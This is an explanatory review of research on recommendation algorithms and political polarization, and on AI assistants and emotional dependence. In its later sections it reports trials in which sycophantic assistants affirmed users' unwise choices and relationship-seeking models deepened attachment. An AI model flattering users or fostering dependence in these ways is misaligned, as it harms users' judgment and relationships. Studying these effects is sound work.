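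Heavy viewers of far-right videos are so rare that a random sample would contain almost none. The researchers therefore selected 93 histories with light, medium or heavy far-right viewing and 32 from centrist users, and ran each history between two and three times on average.

For centrist users, the bots' videos were about as neutral as the person's own. For far-right users, all three rules led to more moderate videos than the person had chosen, and the gap was widest for the heaviest viewers. Each far-right video among the first 60 widened the "up next" gap by about 0.003, so 30 of them would widen it by about 0.09, or slightly more than one SD. The homepage was the most moderate source. The gap stayed the same as the bots went further, so the bots' videos did not become more extreme.

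At reviewers' suggestion, the researchers ran further checks. They found much the same for people who mostly watched far-left videos. To test whether subscriptions affected YouTube's recommendations, they also had the bots that copied the 17 heaviest far-right histories subscribe to each person's three most visited channels, and the results barely changed.

The experiment also helped explain a pattern from the 2021 panel, in which people who watched several far-right videos in a row tended to watch more of them later. The run was apparently a sign that the person's interests had already changed, rather than a brief interest that YouTube's recommendations had amplified. After the same run of videos, the bots that followed recommendations saw more moderate material than the real people went on to watch.

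In a second experiment, bots with far-right histories switched to the videos of a centrist user. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 videos. The homepage changed more slowly, especially for bots with longer histories, and still included a few far-right videos after 90. Users who want to stop seeing far-right videos can apparently do so by changing what they watch, though some will keep appearing for a while.

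These results are strong evidence against the idea that YouTube leads passive viewers to more extreme videos, at least as the site worked in early 2023. They are weaker evidence that recommendations contribute nothing to extreme viewing. The person whose history the control bot copied was using YouTube with recommendations on and may have found some of those videos through them. The gap therefore compares choosing one's own videos on YouTube with following its recommendations, but doesn't show what people would watch without recommendations. A viewer might also click the one far-right video in a list of 30, which a bot choosing at random would usually miss. Recommendations could then supply much of that person's extreme viewing, even though following them blindly would lead to milder videos.

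### Where the preferences came from

A more basic objection is that earlier recommendations may have created the preferences. Suppose YouTube recommended a far-right channel in 2017 to a man who had never heard of it, and he subscribed and by 2020 was watching it every week. Because he is a subscriber, this viewing doesn't meet the four conditions of Chen and colleagues. The counterfactual-bot method would treat him as someone with a strong taste for the far right. Without that first recommendation, he might never have watched the channel.

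Chen and colleagues accept this. They measured resentment in late 2018, so viewing in 2020 cannot have caused it, but they say YouTube may have introduced some people to such channels earlier and made them more resentful. They therefore make no causal claims. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, which reports experiments on YouTube, likewise notes that a link between attitudes and subscriptions does not show how viewers first came across the material.

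Some evidence suggests that people's attitudes had settled by then. In the preprint, the correlation between people's attitudes in 2018 and 2020 was 0.92 for racial resentment and 0.79 for hostile sexism, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same relative position. But most of these people watched no extremist videos, so a large change in the few who did would hardly affect either figure. It is also hard to explain with fixed tastes why the commenters whom Ribeiro and colleagues traced moved from milder channels to the alt-right, though their interests might have changed for reasons unrelated to YouTube.

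The two studies of real viewers and the bot experiment did not measure whether watching changed what people believed. A systematic review, *What are the effects of different elements of media on radicalization outcomes?*, pooled seven studies and found a correlation of 0.28 between passive exposure to radical content online and radicalization. This modest correlation is equivalent to about 8 per cent of the variation between people, and it could arise because the content radicalized viewers or because radicalized people sought it out.

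Budak and colleagues argue that effects on attitudes usually fade quickly, so harm is unlikely to build up in people who see little of this material. This is reasonable for the typical user, but it does not cover people who watch for hours every week, who they say face the greatest risk.

### What YouTube changed in 2019

The studies also describe different versions of the site. YouTube said its 2019 changes halved the time people spent watching borderline content and harmful misinformation through recommendations. Chen and colleagues note that nobody had independently verified this. If the claim is true, recommendations must have accounted for much of this viewing before the changes, and a study from 2020 or 2023 would have missed that earlier effect.

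The 2021 panel study is the best evidence for the earlier period because most of its data predate the changes. It found no drift towards extreme videos within sessions, but it could not record what YouTube was recommending. Hosseinmardi and the 2024 team say that testing the old algorithm would require recreating the old YouTube, which is impossible as far as they know. They limit their conclusions to the period after 2019. In *Very, Very Few People Are Falling Down the YouTube Rabbit Hole* (2023), the journalist Kaitlyn Tiffany concluded that the crackdown seemed to have worked but that no one would ever know what had been happening before it.

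### The viewers whom averages leave out

These studies probably missed some of the heaviest viewers of extreme videos. All three covered only desktop browsing, so they missed anything watched on a phone. After weighting, 19 per cent of the people who agreed to install Chen and colleagues' extension had voted for Donald Trump in 2016, compared with 33 per cent of everyone surveyed. Since most of the channels in question are on the right, the study may well have undercounted their audience. Chen and colleagues treat their rabbit-hole figures as lower bounds.

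The researchers do not think their findings clear YouTube. Brendan Nyhan, one of Chen's co-authors, said the site hosts extremist videos for free and funnels them to subscribers "in ways that are of great concern" (University of Exeter, *Subscriptions drive views of extremist videos on YouTube, study shows*). Hosseinmardi said she could not claim the platforms were blameless, though she thought they mostly reflected larger problems in society (*What big data reveals about online extremism*, 2021). Julie Millican of Media Matters, a group that monitors far-right misinformation, credited YouTube for its changes but told Popular Science that radicalizing even a small share of users can have deadly consequences.

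Budak and colleagues want platforms to share data on the heaviest consumers and to allow experiments that vary platform features for these users. Such experiments could separate the effect of recommendations from the effect of people's existing tastes, if researchers also measured beliefs and ran the experiments long enough for tastes to change.

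## What happened when feeds were assigned at random

Browsing records could not show whether people watched extreme videos because YouTube recommended them or because they already wanted to see them. Random assignment can separate these explanations because it spreads people who already like partisan material about evenly across the feeds. Researchers can then survey the people assigned to each feed to see whether the groups' beliefs come to differ.

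Participants in these experiments have already seen years of recommendations, which researchers cannot randomize. The experiments also change the feed for only a few thousand people, while it stays the same for everyone else, including the people who write the posts.

### Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election

Before the 2020 US presidential election, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, let outside academics run experiments on users who had agreed to take part. Meta could not block the results. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that Michael Wagner, whose job was to evaluate the collaboration, called the studies rigorous but said Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence.

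Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, tested the algorithm as a whole. For three months, a randomly chosen group of participants saw the newest posts first, while the others kept the usual ranked feed. The change made both platforms less absorbing. People with the ranked feed spent 73 per cent more time each day than the average US user, and people with the chronological feed spent 37 per cent more, which works out at about a fifth less time than the first group. (Both figures also show that the participants were unusually heavy users.)

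The content changed too. Annenberg School for Communication's *First Findings from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Election Study Released* gives the figures for Facebook:

| Type of content | Average share of feed | Change with chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| Political | 13.5% | up 15.2% |
| From untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | up 68.8% |
| Uncivil | 3.2% | down 43% |

Yet the two groups did not differ significantly in political knowledge, polarization on the issues, or affective polarization, which is the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other party.

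The changes may have cancelled each other out, since participants saw more untrustworthy content but less incivility. Other experiments in the project make this explanation less likely, because they changed narrower parts of the feed and also found no effect on attitudes. One team removed all reshared posts from Facebook feeds, which cut political news by more than half and left people knowing less about the news, but no less polarized. For *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), researchers reduced posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users and found no effect on eight measures of attitudes. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* also reports no effect on attitudes from removing political advertisements for six weeks. In *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, Bergeron-Boutin,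 Nyhan and colleagues (2026) cut content from untrustworthy sources by about 70 per cent, and even people who had previously seen a lot of it did not measurably change their views.

Together, these findings are strong evidence that adjusting a feed for a few weeks or months has little effect on polarization during an American presidential campaign. The researchers doubted that they could conclude much more, because three months may be too short and people hear about a presidential election from many other sources. Iyer also reports their concern that participants' friends still had ranked feeds. If the algorithm influenced what those friends saw and shared, it also influenced what appeared in participants' chronological feeds.

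The political scientist Kevin Munger takes this objection further. He argues that looking for effects on individual users is a habit from the age of broadcasting, and that content producers respond more strongly than users because they chase the likes and views that platforms report to them. If ranking rewards angry posts, producers may write more of them, and these then reach people in both groups, so a comparison between the groups would miss the effect. Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies* adds that the chronological feed is a poor stand-in for a world without algorithms, because people had joined groups and followed pages expecting Facebook to sort the results.

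### A copy of YouTube with slanted recommendations

Naijia Liu and colleagues did not need a platform's permission because they built their own site, which looked like YouTube and used real YouTube videos. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* reports four experiments on the site, for which they recruited 8,883 Americans. The first experiment was about gun control, and the other three were about the minimum wage.

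In the first three experiments, each person started with an assigned video and then chose what to watch next from four recommendations, up to five videos in total. For half of the people in the comparison, chosen at random, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just watched. The other half got two recommendations from each side. Participants answered questions about the policy a week beforehand and again straight afterwards, and the researchers averaged the answers into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

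The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Compared with people of the same politics who got balanced recommendations, liberals chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often, and conservatives chose them 12 points less often. Most attitudes did not change detectably. The two exceptions were in the third experiment, where slanted recommendations made conservatives 0.03 more conservative on the scale and shifted moderates who had started with a conservative video by 0.05.

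Liu and colleagues point out that their sessions averaged 23 minutes, far longer than the exposure in most persuasion experiments, and that they could have detected effects as small as 0.02 to 0.04. But the two versions of the site differed by only one recommendation in four. Each person made at most four choices, so a difference of 6 to 12 points amounts to a quarter or half of a video per person. That is unlikely to have changed many minds about gun control. Moderates did respond to a larger contrast. When the recommendations were slanted, those who started with a conservative video ended up slightly more conservative than those who started with a liberal one.

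The fourth experiment tested the rabbit hole idea more directly. Participants could not choose their videos and watched a sequence that either grew more extreme or stayed equally extreme throughout. The escalating sequences had no additional effect. This is the best evidence so far that escalation is not especially persuasive, at least within one sitting and for videos about the minimum wage. The researchers say they cannot rule out effects that build up over months or years, or effects on a small, susceptible group.

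### Switching X's algorithm on and off

All the Meta feed experiments took something away from people who already used an algorithmic feed. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also tested what happens when people start using one. X, formerly Twitter, let its users choose between "For you", an algorithmic feed that adds posts from accounts they do not follow, and "Following", which shows only the accounts they follow, newest first. The researchers could therefore run an experiment without X's help by paying people to stay on one feed.

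The researchers recruited active American users through YouGov in July 2023 and randomly assigned each to a feed for about seven weeks. They offered participants $2.50 to stay on that feed and take a second survey, which 4,965 completed. Compliance was good for such a small payment. Among participants who let the researchers check with a browser extension, 89 per cent were on their assigned feed.

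Before the study, 76 per cent of participants had used the algorithmic feed and 24 per cent the chronological one, so the researchers had two experiments. Among the 1,206 people who had used the chronological feed, they compared those who switched to the algorithmic feed with those who didn't. They made the reverse comparison among the 3,759 who had used the algorithmic feed. The table shows the effect of switching, in percentage points.

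| Outcome | Switching on | Switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues important to Republicans, such as crime and immigration | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Does not view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Chance does not easily explain the differences in the first column, while those in the second are all compatible with no effect. When the researchers combined all the questions on policy and current events, switching on moved people 0.12 SD in a conservative direction, with a plausible range from 0.04 to 0.21. If switching off had undone this, the same measure would have fallen by about 0.12 SD, but it rose by 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. The switching-off comparison had three times as many participants, so a small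 sample cannot explain this result.

Neither switch affected people's party identification or affective polarization. If Gauthier and colleagues had measured only those two things, they would have reported no political effect. Measures of polarization also miss any shift that moves both sides the same way, because the gap between them doesn't change. An audit of influence therefore needs to measure specific opinions that could plausibly change within weeks, such as views of a current war, as well as long-held loyalties.

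The effect seems to have been concentrated among Republicans and independents, with Democrats largely unaffected, though the sample was too small to test this reliably.

### Why switching off did not reverse the change

Gauthier and colleagues looked for the explanation in people's feeds, using the browser extension to save the first 100 posts each volunteer would see under each setting. The algorithm raised the share of conservative posts from 14.6 to 17.1 per cent and the share of posts by political activists from 21.5 to 27.3 per cent. It lowered the share of posts by news organizations from 26.7 to 11.3 per cent.

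People who switched to the algorithm then began to follow some of the accounts it had shown them, especially those of conservative activists. Posts from accounts a person follows also appear in their chronological feed. After seven weeks, the chronological feeds of people who had switched contained about 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. If this explanation is right, someone who gives up the algorithm after years of use will still see much of what it led them to, because they now follow those accounts.

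The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the change in attitudes. Only 556 people in the switching-on comparison let the researchers see whom they followed, so a difference of 3.7 points amounts to about ten people. No one in the experiment had the algorithm turned on and then off again, though doing so would have tested the explanation directly.

The two comparisons also involved different kinds of people. Users of the chronological feed were slightly older and better educated and used X more often. The asymmetry remained after adjusting for such differences, but the researchers acknowledge that people who choose their own feed settings might also differ in personality and might respond differently to the same posts. These people may also have encountered the algorithm before, since Twitter introduced it in 2016. In Science Media Centre Spain's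 *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), Celia Díaz Catalán, a researcher at the Complutense University of Madrid, noted that the study does not show how the algorithm would affect someone who had just joined.

Whatever the reason for the asymmetry, it shows how easily a removal experiment can be misread. Such an experiment compares people who keep using a product with people who stop:

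removal estimate = average Y(used, still using) − average Y(used, then stopped)

The total influence of their use so far is a different quantity:

influence to date = average Y(used, still using) − average Y(never used)

The effect of stopping use equals the effect of having started only if people who stop return to where they would have been had they never started. Suppose a year of use moves people from 50 to 60 on a 100-point scale, and they stay at 60 even if they stop. A removal experiment would show no difference, although the product has moved everyone by 10 points. A null result from removal therefore rules out influence that depends on continued use, but not influence that persists after people stop.

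Gauthier and colleagues suggest that this is why the Meta experiment with chronological feeds found nothing. They may be right, but other differences between the platforms could also explain the results. X is more political, and its owner's preferences may affect what the algorithm promotes. Nobody has run the equivalent switching-on experiment on Facebook.

Established users can still respond to a change in their feed. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on X during the 2024 campaign. The researchers used a language model to find posts that expressed partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes, then moved these posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 people for ten days. This changed affective polarization, which three months of chronological feeds on Facebook had not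 done. A chronological feed may be the wrong treatment for detecting the effect of hostile posts, since it changes so much else.

### Paying people to leave altogether

A deactivation experiment removes the whole product, including the accounts that people follow. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest such experiment, which was also part of the Meta project and covered 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. All of them used the platform for more than 15 minutes a day and had said they were willing to leave it temporarily for money.

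The researchers paid a random 27 per cent of participants $150 to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the election. The others got $25 to deactivate for the first week only. This made the two groups' experiences more alike, so that their dropout rates would be less likely to differ and participants would be less likely to guess what answers the researchers wanted. But because both groups deactivated for the first week, the experiment could measure the effect of only the remaining five.

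Some people logged in anyway. On a typical day during those five weeks, 15 to 20 per cent of the deactivation group used the platform, compared with about 90 per cent before the experiment. The researchers scored each person's compliance as:

compliance = (average use in control group − own use) / average use in control group

Compliance is based on the share of days on which a person visited the platform. Someone who never visited scores 1, and someone who visited as often as the control group average scores 0. Dividing the intention-to-treat effect by the difference in average compliance between the groups gives the effect of leaving completely. If 300 out of 500 people quit and the rest don't change their use, average compliance is 0.6, so a 3-point difference between the groups implies an effect of 3 / 0.6 = 5 points on those who quit. The researchers' estimates apply only to people who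 would leave for $150.

Leaving Facebook reduced political participation by 0.17 SD, mainly because people posted about politics and signed petitions less often online. Leaving Instagram reduced participation by 0.09 SD. People who left Facebook were also 0.10 SD worse at telling real news events from invented ones. Leaving either platform had no significant effect on polarization, and the results rule out effects on issue polarization larger than 0.04 SD. Leaving Facebook may have slightly reduced votes for Trump, but the result narrowly missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

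Gauthier and colleagues argue that deactivation has political effects because, unlike a chronological feed, it cuts people off from the accounts they follow. The 2020 results support this only weakly. A smaller experiment before the 2018 midterm elections, in which leaving Facebook reduced issue polarization by 0.10 SD, supports it better. Allcott and colleagues suggest that political news was so abundant in 2020 that losing one source made less difference.

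The results also depend on what people did instead of using Facebook. The researchers tracked some participants' phones and found that people who left Facebook spent about 2 extra minutes a day on Instagram, 8 on other social media and 1 on news apps. This replaced about a quarter of the 43 minutes a day that the control group spent on Facebook's app.

Outside politics, the most consistent finding is a small improvement in mood. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* reports a deactivation experiment during the 2022 French presidential election. It combines the results with those of earlier trials and estimates that leaving Facebook raises well-being by 0.05 SD. In the weeks after Allcott and colleagues stopped paying people to deactivate, the deactivation group still spent 23 per cent less time on Facebook than the control group, and 15 per cent less on Instagram.

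Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users to take part, and fewer than two in every thousand ended up in the main sample. Many of the others no doubt ignored the invitation, but the sample also left out anyone unwilling to go six weeks without Facebook. This is a bigger problem for studying dependence than for studying politics, because the people who refuse to stop may be the most dependent. A later deactivation experiment with ChatGPT has the same problem.

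## The case that sustained assistant use changes people

Critics of recommenders worry about what a platform shows people, but the main worry about assistants is the relationship users can form with them. On this view, someone who gets patient, friendly replies every day becomes attached to the assistant and gradually turns to it instead of other people, even if no single conversation does any harm.

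Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, describe how people who never wanted an artificial friend could come to depend on an assistant emotionally. Suppose a worker asks an assistant to help with a tense email and complains about a colleague along the way. The reply is more sympathetic than she expected. The next time she is upset, it is late and her friends are asleep, so she tells the assistant about her day. Shi and colleagues argue that each good experience makes people more likely to turn to the assistant again. They add that companies profit from frequent use and so have reason to make assistants agreeable. They cite a survey in which about a quarter of American users had turned to AI for emotional support, although such support makes up only around 3 per cent of interactions with ChatGPT and Claude.

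If they are right, warmer assistants should create more attachment than colder ones, and people who give up their assistant should spend more time with other people. Researchers have tested both predictions in randomized experiments.

### The trouble with comparing heavy and light users

In an early four-week trial of ChatGPT, Fang and colleagues tested whether the way an assistant talks affects its users. They combined three ways of talking with three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended), giving nine groups of about 109 people each. They found no significant effects of either factor on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. Heavier users ended up lonelier and more dependent, but participants chose how long to talk, so the trial can't show that heavier use was the cause.

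That link need not be causal, even after adjusting for how lonely people were at the start. Suppose a man's girlfriend leaves him in the second week, after the first survey. He is lonelier by the end of the month, and he has more free evenings to talk to ChatGPT. In the data he is a heavy user who became lonelier, even if ChatGPT had no effect on him. To find out what extra use does, researchers would have to assign usage time at random, for example by asking half the participants to talk for five minutes a day and the other half for thirty.

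The lack of differences between the nine groups is not very reassuring either. Participants averaged only about five minutes a day, and because every group used the same product, the trial could not detect an effect common to all nine.

Shi and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the trial, examined whether participants preferred to discuss personal issues with a human or an AI, as reported at the start and end of the trial. Among those assigned to personal conversations, the preference for humans fell by 10.3 per cent and the preference for AI rose by 11.6 per cent. Open-ended conversations produced smaller shifts, of 5.4 and 9.5 per cent respectively, and non-personal conversations produced almost none. Because the researchers assigned topics at random, this is better evidence of influence than the link with heavy use. But Shi and colleagues report no formal test of the difference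 between the groups, and they acknowledge that people may not act on their stated preferences.

### Making an assistant warmer by degrees

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied the assistant's manner much more strongly. As a language model processes a conversation, it represents the text as long lists of numbers, which determine what it writes next. A steering vector is a further list of numbers that researchers add to the model's own to push its replies towards some trait. Kirk and colleagues trained one for "relationship-seeking", which includes humour, simulated emotion, claims to have lived through things and signs of interest in the user. They controlled its strength with a multiplier, λ:

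steered numbers = model's own numbers + λ × steering vector

The model behaves normally at λ = 0, is very warm and personal at +1, and is formal and distant at −1, where the vector is subtracted. The researchers used a vector rather than written instructions because it allows small, even steps and participants cannot easily override it in conversation. They made five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model far smaller than the leading assistants.

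In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one of these versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The trial randomly assigned which version they got, whether they discussed personal matters or British policy debates, and whether the model could use their earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions a month later.

Kirk and colleagues looked for a pattern known from addiction research, which distinguishes liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the urge to have it again. The two usually go together, but a gambler may keep wanting to bet after it has stopped being fun. To measure liking, the researchers asked people after each conversation how engaging and likeable the model was. Their main measure of wanting was separation distress, meaning how sad people felt each week when the conversations ended.

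The table compares the warm versions (λ above zero) with the cold ones (λ below zero). All four measures run from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Warm minus cold | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 | Gap shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| Separation distress | +6.0 | Rose for all versions, faster for warm ones |
| Feeling understood by the model | +10.3 | Fell for all versions, faster for warm ones |
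| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Measured only before and after |

The gap in how much people liked the warm and cold versions clearly narrowed. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per conversation and ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19, so about half of the narrowing came from people liking the cold versions more.

The evidence on wanting is weaker. Separation distress rose by about 2 points a week, but most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose the model, so some of it may be a reaction to the end of the study. The additional rise for warm versions only just reached statistical significance. Because everyone followed the same schedule of conversations, the trial could not show whether attached users would have chosen to talk to the model more.

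As a check on self-reports, the researchers let participants say goodbye to the model at the end, which took extra time. Forty-four per cent did. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high in this main trial as in the trial where people had a single conversation, but people were not randomly assigned between the two trials. Within the main trial, people were not significantly more likely to say goodbye to warm versions of the model than to cold ones.

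The evidence about intentions is more persuasive. After a month of conversations, people who had talked to a warm version were more inclined to seek AI companionship than people who had talked to a cold one, after adjusting for their earlier intentions. The researchers found no such difference a month later among people who had only one conversation. Repetition therefore seems to matter, as we would expect from the argument about attachment.

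Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting rose or fell over the month. The largest group, 45 per cent, showed a rise in both. Another 23 per cent wanted the model more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as a signal of dependency forming. To compare this risk between versions, they used a figure from epidemiology:

number needed to harm = 1 / (risk with warm version − risk with cold version)

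For every 23 people who got a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed this pattern, a difference of about 4 percentage points. When people who discussed personal matters with a warm version were compared with people who discussed politics with a cold one, there was about one more for every 11. These figures describe the direction of two trends over four weeks, and some people would show the pattern by chance, so they should not be read as rates of addiction.

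Engagement, attachment and interest in future companionship all peaked at a warmth of about λ = 0.5, and people found the warmest version somewhat off-putting. The researchers scored 100 other models on the same kind of behaviour and put the median model released in 2025 at about 0.28. If that is right, ordinary assistants were already fairly close to the level that creates the most attachment, and they had been getting warmer since 2023.

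The warm versions slightly improved people's mood straight after a conversation, though this benefit shrank over the month. They had no detectable effect on psychosocial health. The difference between warm and cold versions was 0.00 SD for emotional health (plausible range −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 SD for social health. People who discussed personal matters ended the month with emotional health 0.06 SD worse than people who discussed politics. Compared with people who had a single conversation, however, those who discussed personal matters all month did no worse and those who discussed politics did better, so the gap does not show that confiding in an assistant is harmful. The researchers suggest that personal conversations took up time that could have done more good, although this comparison was not randomized.

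Using the warm versions for a month also raised people's belief that AI really is conscious and has feelings by about 5 points on a 100-point scale, though most still thought it isn't conscious. A single conversation had no such effect.

### Three weeks of agreement

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues report a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans, designed to separate the effect of an assistant's agreement from that of its warmth. Participants in three groups each had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas with a version of GPT-4o that affirmed their views, stayed neutral or challenged them, depending on the group. A fourth group had no conversations. The researchers chose situations in which the user might be acting unwisely, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that uncritical support could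 do harm.

At the end of the study, people who had talked to the sycophantic version felt nearly as understood by it as by the people in their lives. The gap was 0.13 points on average, compared with 0.56 for people who had talked to the neutral version. They were also nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. They were less satisfied with their real social lives, rating them 5.51 on a 7-point scale, against 5.70 in the neutral group, a difference of 0.20 SD.

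This supports the idea that an assistant can change how people feel about their friends, but it does not show that the assistant replaces those friends. Both groups spent about the same amount of time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues had planned to examine satisfaction but classed it as exploratory, and three of their four main outcomes did not differ between the groups: feeling understood by other people, intellectual humility, and rating oneself above the average person. The researchers had also deliberately removed any validating language from the comparison chatbot. Someone who gives up an ordinary assistant, which will flatter them some of the time, might notice a smaller difference.

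The effects on the main outcomes were no stronger among people with few social ties, although public concern has centred on isolated users. In a separate study, 500 people tried all three versions without knowing which was which, and 55 per cent chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. If companies let users choose an assistant's style, many may therefore choose the one that made people less satisfied with their friends.

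### A companion compared with word games

These trials mostly compared one chatbot with another, but *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) compared a chatbot with word games. It randomly assigned 183 people to talk to Replika or play games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. The study found no significant differences between the groups in loneliness, social health or how people thought the activity affected their relationships. The Replika group reported a stronger wish for company and support after one and two weeks, but this difference had disappeared by the end of the study.

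The result is evidence against large effects over three weeks, but it is weak evidence about small ones. Only 155 people finished, and a simple two-group comparison with that many people in total would reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 SD or more. The effects in the larger trials were less than half that size. Replika is also a companion, and people paid by researchers to use one may respond differently from people who seek one out.

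Guingrich and Graziano found that people who saw Replika as more humanlike thought it had done more for their relationships with family and friends. But these people did not score higher on a standard scale of social health. Asking users whether a chatbot has affected their social lives may therefore give a different answer from measuring their social lives before and after they use one.

### Two weeks without an assistant

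In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. The control group took the one-day break to make the groups' experiences more alike, as in the Facebook deactivation trial. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and could detect ChatGPT messages sent from other devices, but the researchers had to rely on participants' own reports of using other assistants on their phones.

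About 84 per cent of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and only 3.2 per cent of the conversations collected were about relationships or personal reflection. Few participants were looking for company, so the trial is a good test of whether ordinary use displaces contact with other people.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the group that gave up AI for two weeks than in the control group. The group that gave up AI also reported more frequent in-person interactions (0.18 SD) and more social support (0.10 SD). Two weeks after the break ended, they were still less lonely than the control group, by 0.16 SD. The groups did not differ significantly in emotional state or general psychological well-being at either point, or in time spent working during the break.

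Zhao and colleagues suggest that assistants displace people by answering questions that would otherwise start a conversation. Some participants reported asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues, but only 7.7 per cent of the replies to an open question mentioned turning to people for something they would have asked an AI. About 42 per cent described better social interactions and another 42 per cent little or no change. The results on time spent socializing are also less clear than the paper's abstract suggests. The difference between the groups grew over the two weeks, but the average difference was not statistically significant.

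Loneliness fell more among people who had had a ChatGPT account for longer, but the fall did not vary with minutes of daily use. This fits the idea that assistants gradually become part of people's routines. However, participants were not randomly assigned a date to open their accounts, so the result may reflect differences between the people who joined earlier and later.

#### How far to trust the result

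The researchers chose a sample large enough to detect effects of at least 0.3 SD, but the effect on loneliness is a third of that size. Measuring loneliness five times per person made the estimate more precise than a single comparison would have, but the published figures still imply a plausible range from about 0.01 to 0.19 SD. Results that only just reach significance also tend to be too large. If the true effect were 0.05 SD, for example, the estimate would have reached significance only if chance had nearly doubled it, so the study would usually have missed the effect.

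Dropout is a more serious problem. In the group that gave up AI for two weeks, 85.9 per cent completed the final survey of the main study, compared with 74.3 per cent of the control group. Money may explain the difference, since people could earn $80 for two weeks without AI but only $5.71 for one day. If sociable people in the control group were busy and dropped out, those who remained would be lonelier than the group as a whole, and giving up AI would seem to have helped even if it had done nothing. The pattern would have to be strong to explain the whole result. In a simple comparison of those who finished, the 82 people who left the control group would need to have been about 0.4 SD less lonely than those who stayed, with no such difference in the other group.

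Zhao and colleagues checked for this by giving more weight to people who finished but resembled those who had left. The estimates were "similar in magnitude and direction" to the main ones, and the results were also consistent without demographic adjustments. These checks are useful, particularly because the main analysis differed from the preregistered one. But weighting can only correct for characteristics the researchers measured, so it would not account for people leaving because of something that happened during those two weeks, such as a new relationship.

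The outcomes were also self-reported by people who knew whether they had given up AI. Someone who has gone without ChatGPT for two weeks may expect to feel more connected to others and answer accordingly. The follow-up gives some reason to suspect this. The treatment group reported spending 0.43 SD less time on AI than the control group, but among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the groups did not differ significantly in time spent, messages or sessions. The records cover fewer people and only one product, so the self-reports could still be right. However, the records cannot confirm that people had cut back, and there is no comparable record of how often they saw their friends.

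Finally, like the Facebook trial, this one included only people willing to stop for money, in this case $40 a week. People who would have refused might benefit more from giving up AI, or it might just make them miserable. An OpenAI research grant helped pay participants, but Zhao and colleagues say the company had no role in the design, the analysis or the decision to publish, and the results are unfavorable to its product.

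Taken at face value, this trial is the best evidence so far that everyday use of an assistant makes people slightly lonelier. The effect is small and dropout was uneven, so it needs repeating with a larger sample and a record of social contact that doesn't depend on memory. The trial also measured the effect of stopping ChatGPT use, and people who had never used ChatGPT might have been less sociable than those who had just spent two weeks deliberately asking other people for help.

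### Whether the questionnaires measure dependence

Unlike loneliness scales, which are decades old, scales for dependence on chatbots are new, and researchers disagree about what they measure. Part of the case for treating heavy use as a possible addiction is that chatbots are always available, respond quickly and personally, and carry little social risk. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* argues that these features could reinforce use, as in known behavioural addictions.

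The case also rests on what some users say about themselves. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 334 Reddit entries by people who described their use as addictive, and distinguished escapist role-play, artificial companionship and "epistemic rabbit holes". These accounts are good evidence that some people struggle to stop, but they cannot show how common the problem is, because people who post about addiction are not representative of users.

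Critics object that heavy use is not an addiction unless it does harm. *People are not becoming “AIholic”* (2025) counts at least four scales for ChatGPT addiction, all modelled on the criteria for substance use disorders. It argues that calling something an addiction requires convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, distress and difficulty functioning, which studies of chatbots had not provided. A student who uses ChatGPT for every essay and feels lost without it could score highly on some of the scales' questions, but so could someone who depends on a calculator or a car if the questions were about those.

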